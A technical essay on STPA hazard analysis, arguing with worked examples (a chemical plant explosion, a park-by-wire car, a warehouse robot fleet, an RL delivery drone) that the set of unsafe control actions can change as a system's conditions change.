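# Non-stationary unsafe control actions: why a fixed hazard analysis misses risks that appear as an AI system's conditions change

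## What makes a control action unsafe, and how does STPA find such actions?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers usually do most of it before the system goes into service. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst lists the commands that people and machines in the system can give, and works out the circumstances in which each would be dangerous. Aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems. The finished list describes the system as the analysts knew it. Systems and their surroundings change afterwards, so a command that was harmless at the time of the analysis can become dangerous even if the command itself stays the same.

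Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who originated STPA, describes such a case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). At a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, one step in restarting the reactors was to warm them with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. Tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst pellets inside, so the step was safe. Over time the composition of the pellets changed, but nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the operators restarted the plant after a short maintenance stop and warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, as the procedure required. The liquid reacted with the pellets, gas built up, and the reactor exploded.

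### Accidents without a broken part

The plant's safety equipment worked as designed. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle. Meanwhile, the operators thought the pressure swings were normal. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, and added heat.

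Many older methods of hazard analysis look for failures. In a fault tree, for example, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, often with a probability for each. A valve that closes correctly at a bad moment does not fit easily into such a tree. Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model, or general account of why accidents happen. In STAMP, safety is a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents result from inadequate control. Control can be lost because a part breaks, a software requirement is missing, or managers allow a change without review.

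John Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) illustrates the idea with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. In Thomas's account, the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the footpad sensors, within the range the designers expected, and they sent a brief signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as its specification required, and every other component also met its specification. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018), and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

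AI systems can go wrong in the same way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a larger system might behave exactly as its training shaped it to and still lead to a hazard.

Most of the evidence on how much more STPA finds than older methods comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, often involving software. Leveson is more cautious about HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which a team looks for deviations from the intended operating conditions. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of the published ones set experienced HAZOP teams against beginners in STPA. The comparison she rates highest is telling but covers only one fertiliser plant, where an expert HAZOP team recommended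 436 actions and still missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios. These steps can be applied to a car whose computer can shift the transmission into park. In *An Integrated Approach to Requirements Development and Hazard Analysis*, Thomas, Sgueglia and colleagues (2015) tried STPA on a similar system, a generic "shift-by-wire" design in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the gear lever and the transmission.

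A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. For a car, Thomas starts with death or serious injury and with damage to the car or to objects outside it. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard, labeled H-1 here, is "the car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects". Ice on the road is not a hazard, because the designers cannot control it. Neither is "the car is moving", because a car that never moves is useless. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and leaving causes such as brake failure out of the wording, because guessing at a cause early makes other causes easy to overlook.

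The second step produces the control structure, a model of who or what controls what. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. The driver asks for a gear, the computer commands the transmission, and sensors report wheel speed and gear position back to the computer. The manufacturer and the regulator can appear higher up in the same diagram. An arrow means only that a command can travel that way. At this step, the analyst has not yet examined whether the receiver will obey.

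Every controller in the diagram, human or machine, acts on a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of what it controls. A driver's process model is mental, while the car computer's is a set of software variables, such as speed, gear and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. Feedback keeps the model current, and when feedback is late, wrong or absent, the model stops matching the facts. Some of the model may not come from feedback. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable AI models, notes in its glossary that process models often rest on the developers' assumptions. At Moerdijk, designers and operators shared such an assumption, that the catalyst was harmless.

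### Four ways for one command to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for the conditions under which each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a command that leads to a hazard if the controller gives it in a particular context and under worst-case environmental conditions. Failing to give a necessary command also counts.

Whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. Shifting a car into park is safe in a parking bay but unsafe at motorway speed. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included a command in the design if it were unsafe in all circumstances. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, follows the same rule that no control action is unsafe in itself.

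A command can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete. The table shows all four for the park command. Its right-hand column lists the constraint derived from each UCA, which is a rule the controller must obey.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The computer does not command park when the driver has left the stopped car [H-1] | Must command park when the driver has left the stopped car |
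| Provided | The computer commands park while the car is moving [H-1] | Must not command park while the car is moving |
| Wrong time or order | The computer commands park more than X seconds after the driver has left the stopped car [H-1] | Must command park within X seconds of the driver's leaving |
| Wrong duration | The computer stops commanding the park lock while the driver is still away [H-1] | Must keep commanding the lock until the driver is back |

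The X stands for a figure that the engineers still have to set. The last row applies only if the computer must keep sending a signal to hold the lock. If a single command engages the lock, that command has no duration and the row does not apply, but the same danger appears under the separate command to shift out of park, which the computer could give too early. Some commands also have an amount or a direction. An aircraft's automatic brakes can brake too weakly on landing, or harder on one side than on the other, and Leveson and Thomas classify both as "provided".

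A written UCA has five parts. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving [H-1]". The controller is the computer, the type is "provides", the control action is the shift-to-park command, and the context is "while vehicle is moving". The label in brackets links the UCA to a hazard, so a reader can trace it back to the losses to be prevented.

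The context has to state the true condition of the car. "While the computer wrongly registers the car as stopped" would be a mistake, because it describes a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step. An entry does not have to lead to harm every time. A shift into park at walking pace may only jolt the passengers, but it stays on the list because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas also do not let an analyst remove a UCA because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard does not work.

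Engineers obtain the constraints by inverting the UCAs, almost word for word. They can then add the constraints to the software's requirements, build tests from them, or, where the controller is a person, write them into the operating procedure. Each constraint keeps the context of the UCA it came from. A computer that never commands park in a moving car satisfies a constraint about motion, but that doesn't protect against dangers that depend on other conditions.

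### The context table

Analysts can collect contexts from experience and discussion, but they will overlook some. A context table makes the search more systematic. The analyst breaks the context into variables, lists the values each can take, and judges whether the control action is unsafe in each combination. The variables come from the hazards. For example, if H-1 is about keeping a safe distance, it matters whether the car is moving and whether anyone is there to hold it still. For the park command, these two variables give four rows.

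| Car | Driver | If the computer commands park | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | In the seat | Unsafe | Safe |
| Moving | Gone | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Stopped | In the seat | Safe | Safe |
| Stopped | Gone | Safe if prompt, unsafe if late | Unsafe |

The second row has no safe entry because a car that is rolling away with nobody in it may lurch or break its transmission if the computer commands park, and will roll on if the computer does not. No rule about the park command alone can resolve that, so the designers need another measure, such as a function that brakes the car to a stop first. In the last row, the rule about safeguards forbids an analyst from adding the parking brake as a third variable and marking the car as safe whenever the brake is on.

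The computer's process model must include at least the variables in the table, or the computer cannot distinguish between the rows. A car with a wheel-speed sensor but no way to detect the driver could satisfy the constraint about motion but not the one about an empty seat, so the analysis produces a sensor requirement as well as a software rule.

The table's size is one difficulty, because each added two-valued variable doubles the number of rows, and ten such variables produce 1,024. Overlooking a variable is a worse problem, because nothing in the table shows that it is missing. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The region relies on car ferries, which carry cars with their engines off. The devices disabled the cars on board, and the ferry system stopped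 until enough tow trucks arrived to haul them ashore. An analyst who considered only engine state and motion would have marked "disable the car" as safe when the car was moving with its engine off. The table also needed a column for what the car was standing on. Missing variables like this one make the analyst's list of UCAs differ from the true set, which can itself change as conditions do.

### Loss scenarios

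The fourth step is a search for causes. A loss scenario is an account of what could produce a UCA, or of what could stop a correct command from working. Thomas sorts the scenarios by the part of the control loop that goes wrong:

- **The controller.** The sensors correctly report that the car is moving, and the computer commands park all the same, perhaps because its programmers made park the default response to an electrical fault.
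- **The feedback.** The wheels lock on ice and the sensors report zero speed, which is true of the wheels and false of the car. The computer registers a stopped car and commands park.
- **The path of the command.** The driver gets out, the computer rightly commands park, and a damaged cable keeps the command from reaching the transmission.
- **The controlled process.** The command arrives and the lock engages, but the parked car slides down an icy slope with its wheels locked.

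The locked-wheel scenario involves no broken part, and aviation has a similar case. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's wheel-speed reading briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is operating. The brake computer then classifies the aircraft as already stopped and does not brake.

Thomas developed this classification because users found STPA's fourth step improvised compared with the strict format of a UCA. Tests on real projects often exposed previously unknown flaws, but the classification added more rules and required longer training.

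STPA's search for causes already includes change over time. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider control algorithms that become inadequate as things change, sensors that degrade, and processes or environments that have changed. But an analyst can write a scenario for a change only if somebody has thought of it. At Moerdijk, everyone was sure that the catalyst could not react, although a similar change of catalyst had already led to incidents at other Shell installations. Leveson argues that routine checks for changes in the catalyst's composition could have kept that risk under control.

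## How can the set of unsafe control actions change if each one already names its context?

The explosion at Moerdijk looks like a case of a safe command becoming unsafe, but a defender of STPA could argue that only the context changed. Warming a reactor with ethylbenzene was always dangerous if the catalyst could react with the liquid, and harmless otherwise. By 2014 the plant had a catalyst that could react. On this account, the analysts' mistake was to leave that context out.

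### The case for a fixed table

Every UCA names its context, so a change of context cannot make an entry false. Shifting a moving car into park is unsafe, and that remains true after the car has stopped. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a context table for each control action, and a change of circumstances only changes which row applies.

Two other features of STPA support the objection. First, the analyst assumes the worst environment, and so counts a command as unsafe if ice or glare would make it unsafe, even before either occurs. Second, many UCAs are abstract enough to stay valid after large changes. One example is "the controller gives a mobile robot no stop command when a person is within braking distance". This would still be unsafe if a company replaced the robot's brakes, its software and the warehouse, because "braking distance" means whatever distance the robot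 currently needs to stop.

The notation in at least one formal version of STPA reflects this picture. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) divides a finite set of control actions into a safe part and an unsafe part and links each hazard to some of the unsafe actions, without indexing any of these sets by time.

The objection is correct about an ideal table with a column for everything that could matter. Such a table would have columns for the catalyst's composition, the wear on the brakes, the load on the network and the law in force, and it would never need revision. Mathematicians can similarly rewrite a system whose rules change over time as one with fixed rules, by counting whatever changes as part of the system's state. But nobody could ever finish the ideal table. A real table has a handful of columns, and its verdicts hold only while everything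 without a column stays within the range that the analysts assumed. Outside that range, a verdict can reverse even if every value in the row stays the same.

Worst-case reasoning does not remove this dependence, because a worst case needs limits. Without them, every command would be unsafe in every row of the table, since another vehicle might ram a robot that stops, and a robot that keeps going might hit somebody. A table that forbids both would be useless, so analysts fix the conditions they will consider. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a workshop presentation from Amazon Robotics, analyses a transport robot for an indoor warehouse with lighting of 1,000 to 10,000 lux, a top speed of 2 metres per second and at most 40 robots in a zone. Such limits make up the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers mean an automated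 system to operate. Analysts then look for the worst case within those limits, as far as they understand the system at the time.

### A set that depends on the date

An exact definition shows which parts of this picture can move. Let $U_t$ be the true set of unsafe control actions at time $t$. Its members are triples $(a, k, c)$: a control action $a$, one of the four types $k$, and a context $c$, written as values of the recorded variables. A triple belongs to the set if it can lead to a hazard at that time:

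$$U_t = \{(a,k,c) : a \in A_t,\ c \in C_t,\ \text{and under some } d \in D_t \text{ the triple leads to a hazard in } H_t\}$$

$A_t$ contains the control actions that controllers can give at time $t$, $C_t$ the contexts that can occur, and $H_t$ the hazards that follow from the losses stakeholders recognise at that time. $D_t$ contains all the ways the system might respond to a command, given every condition that has no column of its own. The words "under some $d$" express the worst-case rule that one harmful response is enough to make a control action unsafe. The four types have no time subscript because STPA's list of them is complete.

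At Moerdijk the triple was "warm the reactor with ethylbenzene; provided; during a restart". With the original catalyst, $D_0$ contained only harmless responses. The new catalyst added a violent one, so the triple entered $U_t$ even though its wording hadn't changed. To keep $U_t$ fixed, the objector would have to move every such difference out of $D_t$ and into the context, adding a column for each, before it caused harm.

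Under this definition, if new responses become possible and all the old ones remain, the set can gain triples but cannot lose any. If some of the old responses disappear, it can also lose triples.

The term "non-stationary" comes from statistics, where a process is stationary if its probability distribution stays the same over time. It applies only loosely here, because $U_t$ is a set of triples and has no distribution. Writers on STPA do not seem to use the word for UCAs, but the idea is familiar to them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Safety in Operations*, a set of lecture slides based on a book by Leveson, describes change as an inherent part of any system and a common factor in accidents. On this view, safety controls have to stay effective when the environment, the organisation or people's behaviour changes. The closest phrase is "emergent hazards over time", in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani,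 Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems.

### Missed, new and stale entries

Let $L$ be the analysts' list when they finished, at time 0. $L$ can differ from the true set in several ways, which need different repairs.

Some triples are in $U_0$ but not in $L$. These commands were unsafe from the start and the analysts overlooked them, so the analysis was incomplete. The rental company's anti-theft device is an example, because the region already depended on ferries when the company fitted it. Other triples are in $U_t$ but not in $U_0$. These became unsafe later, so even a perfect analyst would have left them off the first list. An analysis that lacks them is outdated. The rental case would have been of this kind if the company had first rented cars only inland, far from any ferry, and later opened a branch on the coast.

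The list can also contain triples that were in $U_0$ and have since left the true set. Obeying these stale entries can be dangerous, even though it seems cautious, because engineers turn each entry into a constraint, and a constraint can forbid a command that the system now needs. Suppose they forbid robots to reverse in warehouse aisles because the robots have no rear sensors. Later they fit the sensors, and the warehouse adopts a fire plan in which robots back out of the aisles to clear the escape routes. If nobody lifts the ban, withholding the reverse command becomes unsafe, because the robots stay in the aisles and block the escape routes.

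Rismani and colleagues define emergent hazards as ones that were "absent or not analyzable at initial design" and that arise as the model, its use or its organisation changes. This definition doesn't distinguish an outdated analysis, which was right until a new hazard appeared, from an incomplete one, which left out a hazard that was already present but that the analysts could not yet analyse.

A second team could have found a missed entry on the first day. Rismani and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which several analysts, perhaps chosen for their different backgrounds, compare their lists. But adding teams cannot uncover an entry that is not yet true. The analysts would have to foresee the change and write it in as a condition, such as "if the catalyst's composition has changed since the last test". The objection is therefore right about changes that somebody foresees, because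 they become ordinary contexts.

### What can change

Each of the dated ingredients in the definition can change by itself. The most visible change is a new command. If a software update lets a robot reverse, the analyst has to judge the reverse command in every context and for all four types, and the work grows with the table. Some systems even generate their actions while they run. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, study systems that reconfigure themselves in response to changes, and sort the reconfigurations by their effect on safety:

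| Type | What the system may choose | When engineers can judge its safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes that do not affect safety-critical functions | No judgement needed for normal operation |
| I | Options from a fixed set, each safe in all operating conditions | Before operation |
| II | Options from a fixed set, each safe only under stated conditions | Before operation, but the system must check the conditions each time |
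| III | Options that nobody has defined, or shown to be safe, in advance | Only during operation |

The objection fits Type II well, because the actions and their conditions are known and the system only has to look up whether an action is unsafe. It fits Type III less well. One of Diemert and Weber's examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle that generates its own combinations of speed and sensor settings and verifies them mathematically while under way. They still wrote 45 UCAs for it at the design stage, the only stage their method covers. One concerns settings whose speed is too high for the sensors after a sensor's measuring rate has changed. Consistent with the objection, this UCA still applies however many new settings the vehicle generates. But it doesn't specify which speeds are too high, and that depends on the state of the sensors at the time.

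Contexts can gain new values. The table for the park command had only two values for the driver, and a moving car with an empty seat was unsafe whatever the computer did. If the manufacturer later adds software that can drive the car alone, a moving car with an empty seat may be normal, and the driver column needs a third value. Until that value is added, the old constraint still applies: the computer must command park promptly whenever the car has stopped and the driver has gone. The driverless car would therefore lock its transmission at every red light.

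A change in policy can also add a controller to a system without any new equipment. Rismani and colleagues analysed a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies. The clinician makes the final decision, so the warning is nominally just information. But where a hospital makes use of the system mandatory, they treat it as a controller, because it then constrains what the clinician may decide. A missing alarm becomes a UCA of the warning system itself, even though the model, its accuracy and the patients have not changed.

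Leveson and Thomas would find this case less troubling. They argue that confusing a control action with feedback seldom affects the results much, because the search for loss scenarios also covers missing and delayed feedback. A careful analysis of the voluntary system should therefore already list the missing alarm among the causes of a clinician's mistake. The new policy would still require a new constraint on a controller that previously had none.

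New losses can change which control actions count as unsafe, even when nothing physical changes. Negri counts downtime as a loss, so the robot's UCAs include a stop command that lasts too long with nobody nearby. A company that cared only about injuries would not list it. Leveson and Thomas allow managers, regulators or customers to define the losses, and any of them can add one later. If a regulator began to treat pictures of identifiable workers as sensitive information, a command to store camera images could become unsafe in every context with a worker in view.

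Changes in dynamics are the hardest to notice because the command, the context table row and the losses stay the same. In another of Diemert and Weber's examples, a water heater chooses among control settings whose safety depends on current conditions, including the inflow. If its information about the inflow is late, it may pick the wrong settings and overheat the water. A context table without a column for inflow would give each setting a single label, safe or unsafe, which could become wrong the next time the inflow changes.

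A controller may also contain fixed assumptions about how the process it controls behaves. Leveson and Thomas point out that the tuning constants in a common type of controller are assumptions of this kind. If the process changes and the constants do not, the controller can start to give unsafe commands even though its program has not changed since it passed its tests.

### From 20 robots to 50

Negri's warehouse provides a worked example of changed dynamics. Its robots carry goods between storage and picking stations around the clock, in a space they share with people. In one loss scenario, the fleet has grown to 50 robots, although the system was designed for 20. Latency, the delay before the system reacts, rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, even though no individual part fails. These scenarios come from a proposed design, not from measurements in a working warehouse. When Negri presented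 them in March 2026, the company had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

A moving robot covers some distance during the delay and some more while it brakes. With speed $v$, latency $\tau$ and deceleration $b$, the distance it needs is

$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Negri gives a top speed of 2 metres per second but no braking deceleration. We assume 2 metres per second squared, so braking alone takes 1 metre. We also assume that the engineers have set the robot to stop when a person is 1.2 metres ahead, and that the person stands still. The table adds a latency of 100 milliseconds, at which the robot needs exactly 1.2 metres to stop.

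| Latency | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed | Result with a 1.2 m trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 ms (fleet of 20) | 0.04 m | 1.04 m | Stops 16 cm short of the person |
| 100 ms | 0.20 m | 1.20 m | Stops at the person |
| 180 ms (fleet of 50) | 0.36 m | 1.36 m | Reaches the person at 0.8 m/s |

The robot, its brakes and its stopping rule are the same in every row, but the rule that keeps people safe with 20 robots leads to a collision with 50.

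A critic could still argue that $U_t$ has not changed if the delay comes before the stop command. In that case, the robot is only 0.84 metres from the person when the motion controller gives the command, and a command at that distance was too late on the first day as well. The extra latency would then be a new cause of an old UCA. This argument fails one level higher in the control structure. In Negri's design, a human operator sends each robot its configuration. Suppose the configuration includes the trigger distance. "Set the trigger to 1.2 metres for a robot that travels at 2 metres per second" is then a control action in a context, and it is safe with 20 robots but unsafe with 50, wherever the delay arises.

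Adding latency or fleet size as a column would restore the fixed table, and Negri did something like this. The context of one UCA is, in effect, "a person is within braking distance and an overloaded fleet has raised latency to 150 milliseconds". An analyst who has thought of overload can therefore treat fleet growth as a move to a row already in the table. But the analyst still has to choose a latency for that row, and 150 milliseconds is less than the 180 in Negri's own scenario. It is also the longest delay the requirements allow, since the controller must give the stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 in all of them. At 150 milliseconds, the robot in the example needs 1.3 metres to stop, so a trigger at 1.2 metres could be too short for as many as one stop in twenty, even in a system that meets its requirement.

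The limit of 40 robots in a zone may not help either. If latency rose linearly between Negri's two figures, it would pass 100 milliseconds at about 35 robots, which the limit allows. But latency in a loaded system seldom rises linearly, so the actual number could be below or above 40 and would have to be measured.

In another of Negri's scenarios, fifteen people and eight robots share a scene, and the total latency reaches 116 milliseconds even though every component works within its specification. The robot then needs 1.23 metres, more than the 1.2-metre trigger allows. If such a crowd could already gather on the first day, the trigger was too short from the beginning, and the growth of the fleet only made the error larger. An investigator who knew only that a robot had stopped too late could not tell whether the analysis had been incomplete from the start or had become outdated.

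Lower speeds would restore the margin. At 1 metre per second, the same robot needs only 0.43 metres, even with a latency of 180 milliseconds. The original design cannot reduce speed in steps as a person comes closer, but Negri proposes a runtime supervisor that would add this ability. The supervisor would change $D_t$ again, this time favourably.

### When an unsafe action only becomes more frequent

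Some changes make a system more dangerous without adding anything to the set. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) discusses how machines that contain large, general-purpose AI models can change after release. Developers may update the model, the operating environment may change, the incoming data may drift, and new interactions may break assumptions made during development. The paper concludes that certification based on a single snapshot before deployment suits such systems poorly. That conclusion is sound, but these changes affect a hazard analysis in different ways. New interactions can add triples to $U_t$, while data drift often only makes a controller commit a known UCA more frequently.

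Negri's lighting scenario is a case of drift. The warehouse's lamps shift from a colour temperature of 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, a bluer white. Over three months, the accuracy of the robot's perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, so its error rate rises more than fourfold, from 1.8% to 8.3%. Nothing in the original design detects the decline. Collisions may not rise by the same factor, since not every error is a missed person.

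Failing to stop for a person within stopping distance is unsafe under both the old and the new lamps, so it was on the list of UCAs from the start and stays there. In STPA, an entry belongs on the list if it can lead to a hazard, however unlikely that is. The list can therefore remain correct while the risk to people in the warehouse grows.

The change does affect other parts of the analysis. If nobody considered the colour of the light, the list of loss scenarios is missing a cause. The operational design domain doesn't exclude the new lamps, because it limits the lighting mainly by brightness, and they can be just as bright as the old ones. Any estimate of risk that assumed 98.2% accuracy is now too low. Negri also requires the robot to detect at least 98% of hazards across its operating conditions, which it would probably no longer do.

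When a controller learns, it can be hard to tell a more frequent UCA from a new one. Rismani and colleagues also analysed an automatic insulin pump, still under development, whose algorithm can adapt its dosing as it operates. Too much insulin for a patient with low blood sugar is unsafe before and after any adaptation, so adaptation changes only how often the algorithm makes that mistake. For somebody who supervises the pump, however, the algorithm is part of the controlled process. A doctor might set a high maximum dose because the algorithm never comes near it. If the algorithm later learns to use the whole range, the same setting for the same patient becomes dangerous. An analyst who assumed the algorithm would stay well below the maximum now has an outdated list, whereas a strict worst-case analyst would have listed the high setting from the start.

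### Which parts of an analysis last

The specific parts of a hazard analysis become outdated faster than the abstract parts. In the robot example, the growth of the fleet changes every level below the top three.

| Level of the analysis | With 20 robots | With 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A robot injures or kills a worker | The same |
| Hazard | A robot touches a worker or comes too close | The same |
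| Abstract UCA | The stop command comes too late for a person within stopping distance | The same |
| Threshold | The robot needs 1.04 m to stop | The robot needs 1.36 m to stop |
| Detailed UCA | The operator sets the trigger below 1.04 m | The operator sets the trigger below 1.36 m |
| Loss scenarios | Causes known for a small fleet | Overload joins them, unless somebody foresaw it |

Rismani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three case studies, which also included text-to-image generators. The search for UCAs needed little modification for AI. It was the search for loss scenarios that identified changes in a model's behaviour, through updates, retraining or wider use, as a recurring class of causes that existing assumptions and safeguards failed to keep up with. This is weak evidence about how lists of UCAs change over time, because the researchers did not follow the systems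 through years of service.

The abstract entries stay valid because they use a phrase such as "too late" or "stopping distance" in place of a quantity that can change. Leveson and Thomas do this explicitly, writing "TBD" (to be determined) wherever a constraint on an aircraft's automatic brakes needs a number. Such a constraint stays true as the aircraft changes, but a computer can't carry it out until someone supplies the numbers, which depend on the dynamics at the time.

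One of Negri's constraints requires a robot to stay farther from every person than its braking distance. The constraint is as valid for 50 robots as for 20, provided that "braking distance" includes the distance the robot travels before the brakes act. The robot in the example would still violate it, because its software uses the figure of 1.2 metres. Losses can change too, but usually through an open decision, such as a new law, that the analysts can learn about. The stopping distance grew by 32 centimetres without any such decision, and the software would keep the old trigger until somebody measured the delay.

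## What happens when vehicles and robots with learned controllers meet new conditions?

Anyone who measured the new delay could correct the warehouse robot's trigger distance, but a learned controller usually has no such number to correct. Learned controllers are often built with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts a neural network until the network picks actions that earn high rewards. The resulting policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, exists only as a large set of numerical weights.

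### Why a network does not fit a context table

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL-STPA* why a learned policy is difficult to analyse one control action at a time. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, and engineers can check each module against its own specification. A network that learns the whole task has no separate module for avoiding obstacles. An analyst who treats the network as a single box cannot list its output for every situation, because position, speed and distance vary continuously and the list would be infinite.

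Retraining adds a second difficulty because a network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update meant for one can alter behaviour in others. In a conventional program, a reviewer can read a changed rule and trace what depends on it. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the side effects of network updates in programs that learn to play Atari video games. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all situations. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Much of the change did not improve the score. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations after the program had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes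 the same side effect in situations outside the training batch.

These figures come from networks in the middle of training. A policy with frozen weights does not churn, and a change in a network's preferred action is not necessarily dangerous. But the results undermine the assumption that retraining changes a network's behavior only in the situations it targets.

### Hazard analysis by experiment

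Senczyszyn and colleagues propose RL-STPA, a method that keeps STPA's first step and replaces much of the later reasoning with tests. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest using sensors for distance, position and motion. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put its package down within half a metre of the target. The hazards are getting too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

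The analysts divide the mission into subtasks instead of using the usual control structure. They can split it by phase, group situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar, or ask experts where it naturally divides. The drone's mission has three subtasks: take-off and flight between points, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The analysts use these subtasks only for testing. The network still learns the mission as a whole, here over 20 million time steps, because training it in pieces could lose useful behaviour that spans several phases.

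They then write UCAs for each subtask. The network picks a new action at every time step, and none of these actions carries the label "avoid the tree", so the analysts treat the whole behaviour as one control action:

| Type | Unsafe control action for obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The drone does not avoid an obstacle that it is approaching |
| Provided | The drone makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle |
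| Wrong time or order | The drone starts to avoid the obstacle too late |
| Wrong duration | The drone does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough |

Leveson and Thomas would put the last entry under "provided", because it concerns an amount. Like the warehouse robot's abstract UCAs, all four would still apply if the equipment or surroundings changed, but they don't show when this particular network is likely to produce them.

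Perturbation tests are meant to supply that information. Testers disturb the simulation in a controlled way and look for the point where the behaviour breaks down. The disturbances can include noisy, delayed or partly blocked sensors, sluggish motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues report tests with different winds and arrangements of trees. Each flight began at a fixed distance from the obstacle, with the target on the far side. Tests that start this way can miss problems in the transitions between subtasks, for example when the drone comes out of the previous phase too fast or at an awkward angle.

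Some findings become operating limits, and others become changes to the training, such as more practice in wind or a larger penalty for flying too close. The analysts then test the new network, revise the UCAs and loss scenarios, and repeat the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable for the mission.

### What 20 flights can show

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested obstacle avoidance over 20 flights per condition. The right-hand column below adds a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated with the standard exact method for proportions.

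| Condition | Success rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 83–100% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–100% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 68–99% |

The drop in performance between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is unlikely to be due to chance. If the drone performed equally well at both wind speeds, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The other differences are uncertain, so the results do not show that the drone does worse at 18 metres per second than at 9, or with three trees than with one.

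They also cannot establish a high level of safety anywhere. A drone that failed on one flight in ten would still complete 20 flights in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of flights fail, the testers would need about 300 flights without a failure. Small failure rates matter because a forest contains many trees. If the drone has a 95% chance of clearing each tree, independent of the others, it clears ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

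The choice of measure is a bigger problem than the sample size. "Success" means that the drone got past the tree. The hazard is coming within 0.25 metres of it, and Senczyszyn and colleagues report that the drone did so even in still air, where its success rate was 100%. Their evaluation includes a penalty that measures this directly:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{min}} - d}{d_{\text{min}}}$$

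Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $d_{\text{min}}$ is the required minimum. The penalty is −1 at 0.20 metres and −5 at contact. The results by wind level give only success rates, so they don't show how the frequency of the hazard changes with the wind. The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size, but it has not shown this under its own definition of the hazard, even for still air.

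### What a wind limit does

A wind limit of 4.5 metres per second belongs in the operational design domain. It marks where the test results apply but doesn't show how the drone behaves in stronger winds. Nobody tested winds between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, so the real safety boundary could lie anywhere in that range. It could also lie below 4.5 if the acceptable failure rate is much lower than one in twenty.

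Somebody also has to enforce the limit. The drone's listed sensors do not include a wind gauge, so the decision falls to whoever launches it, and "the operator launches the drone in a wind above 4.5 metres per second" becomes a new UCA one level higher in the control structure. If the wind rises above the limit during a flight, the limit has already failed, and it does not specify whether the drone should land, turn back or continue. It also restricts only wind, so a company that moved its deliveries to a denser forest could obey it on every flight and still operate outside the tested conditions.

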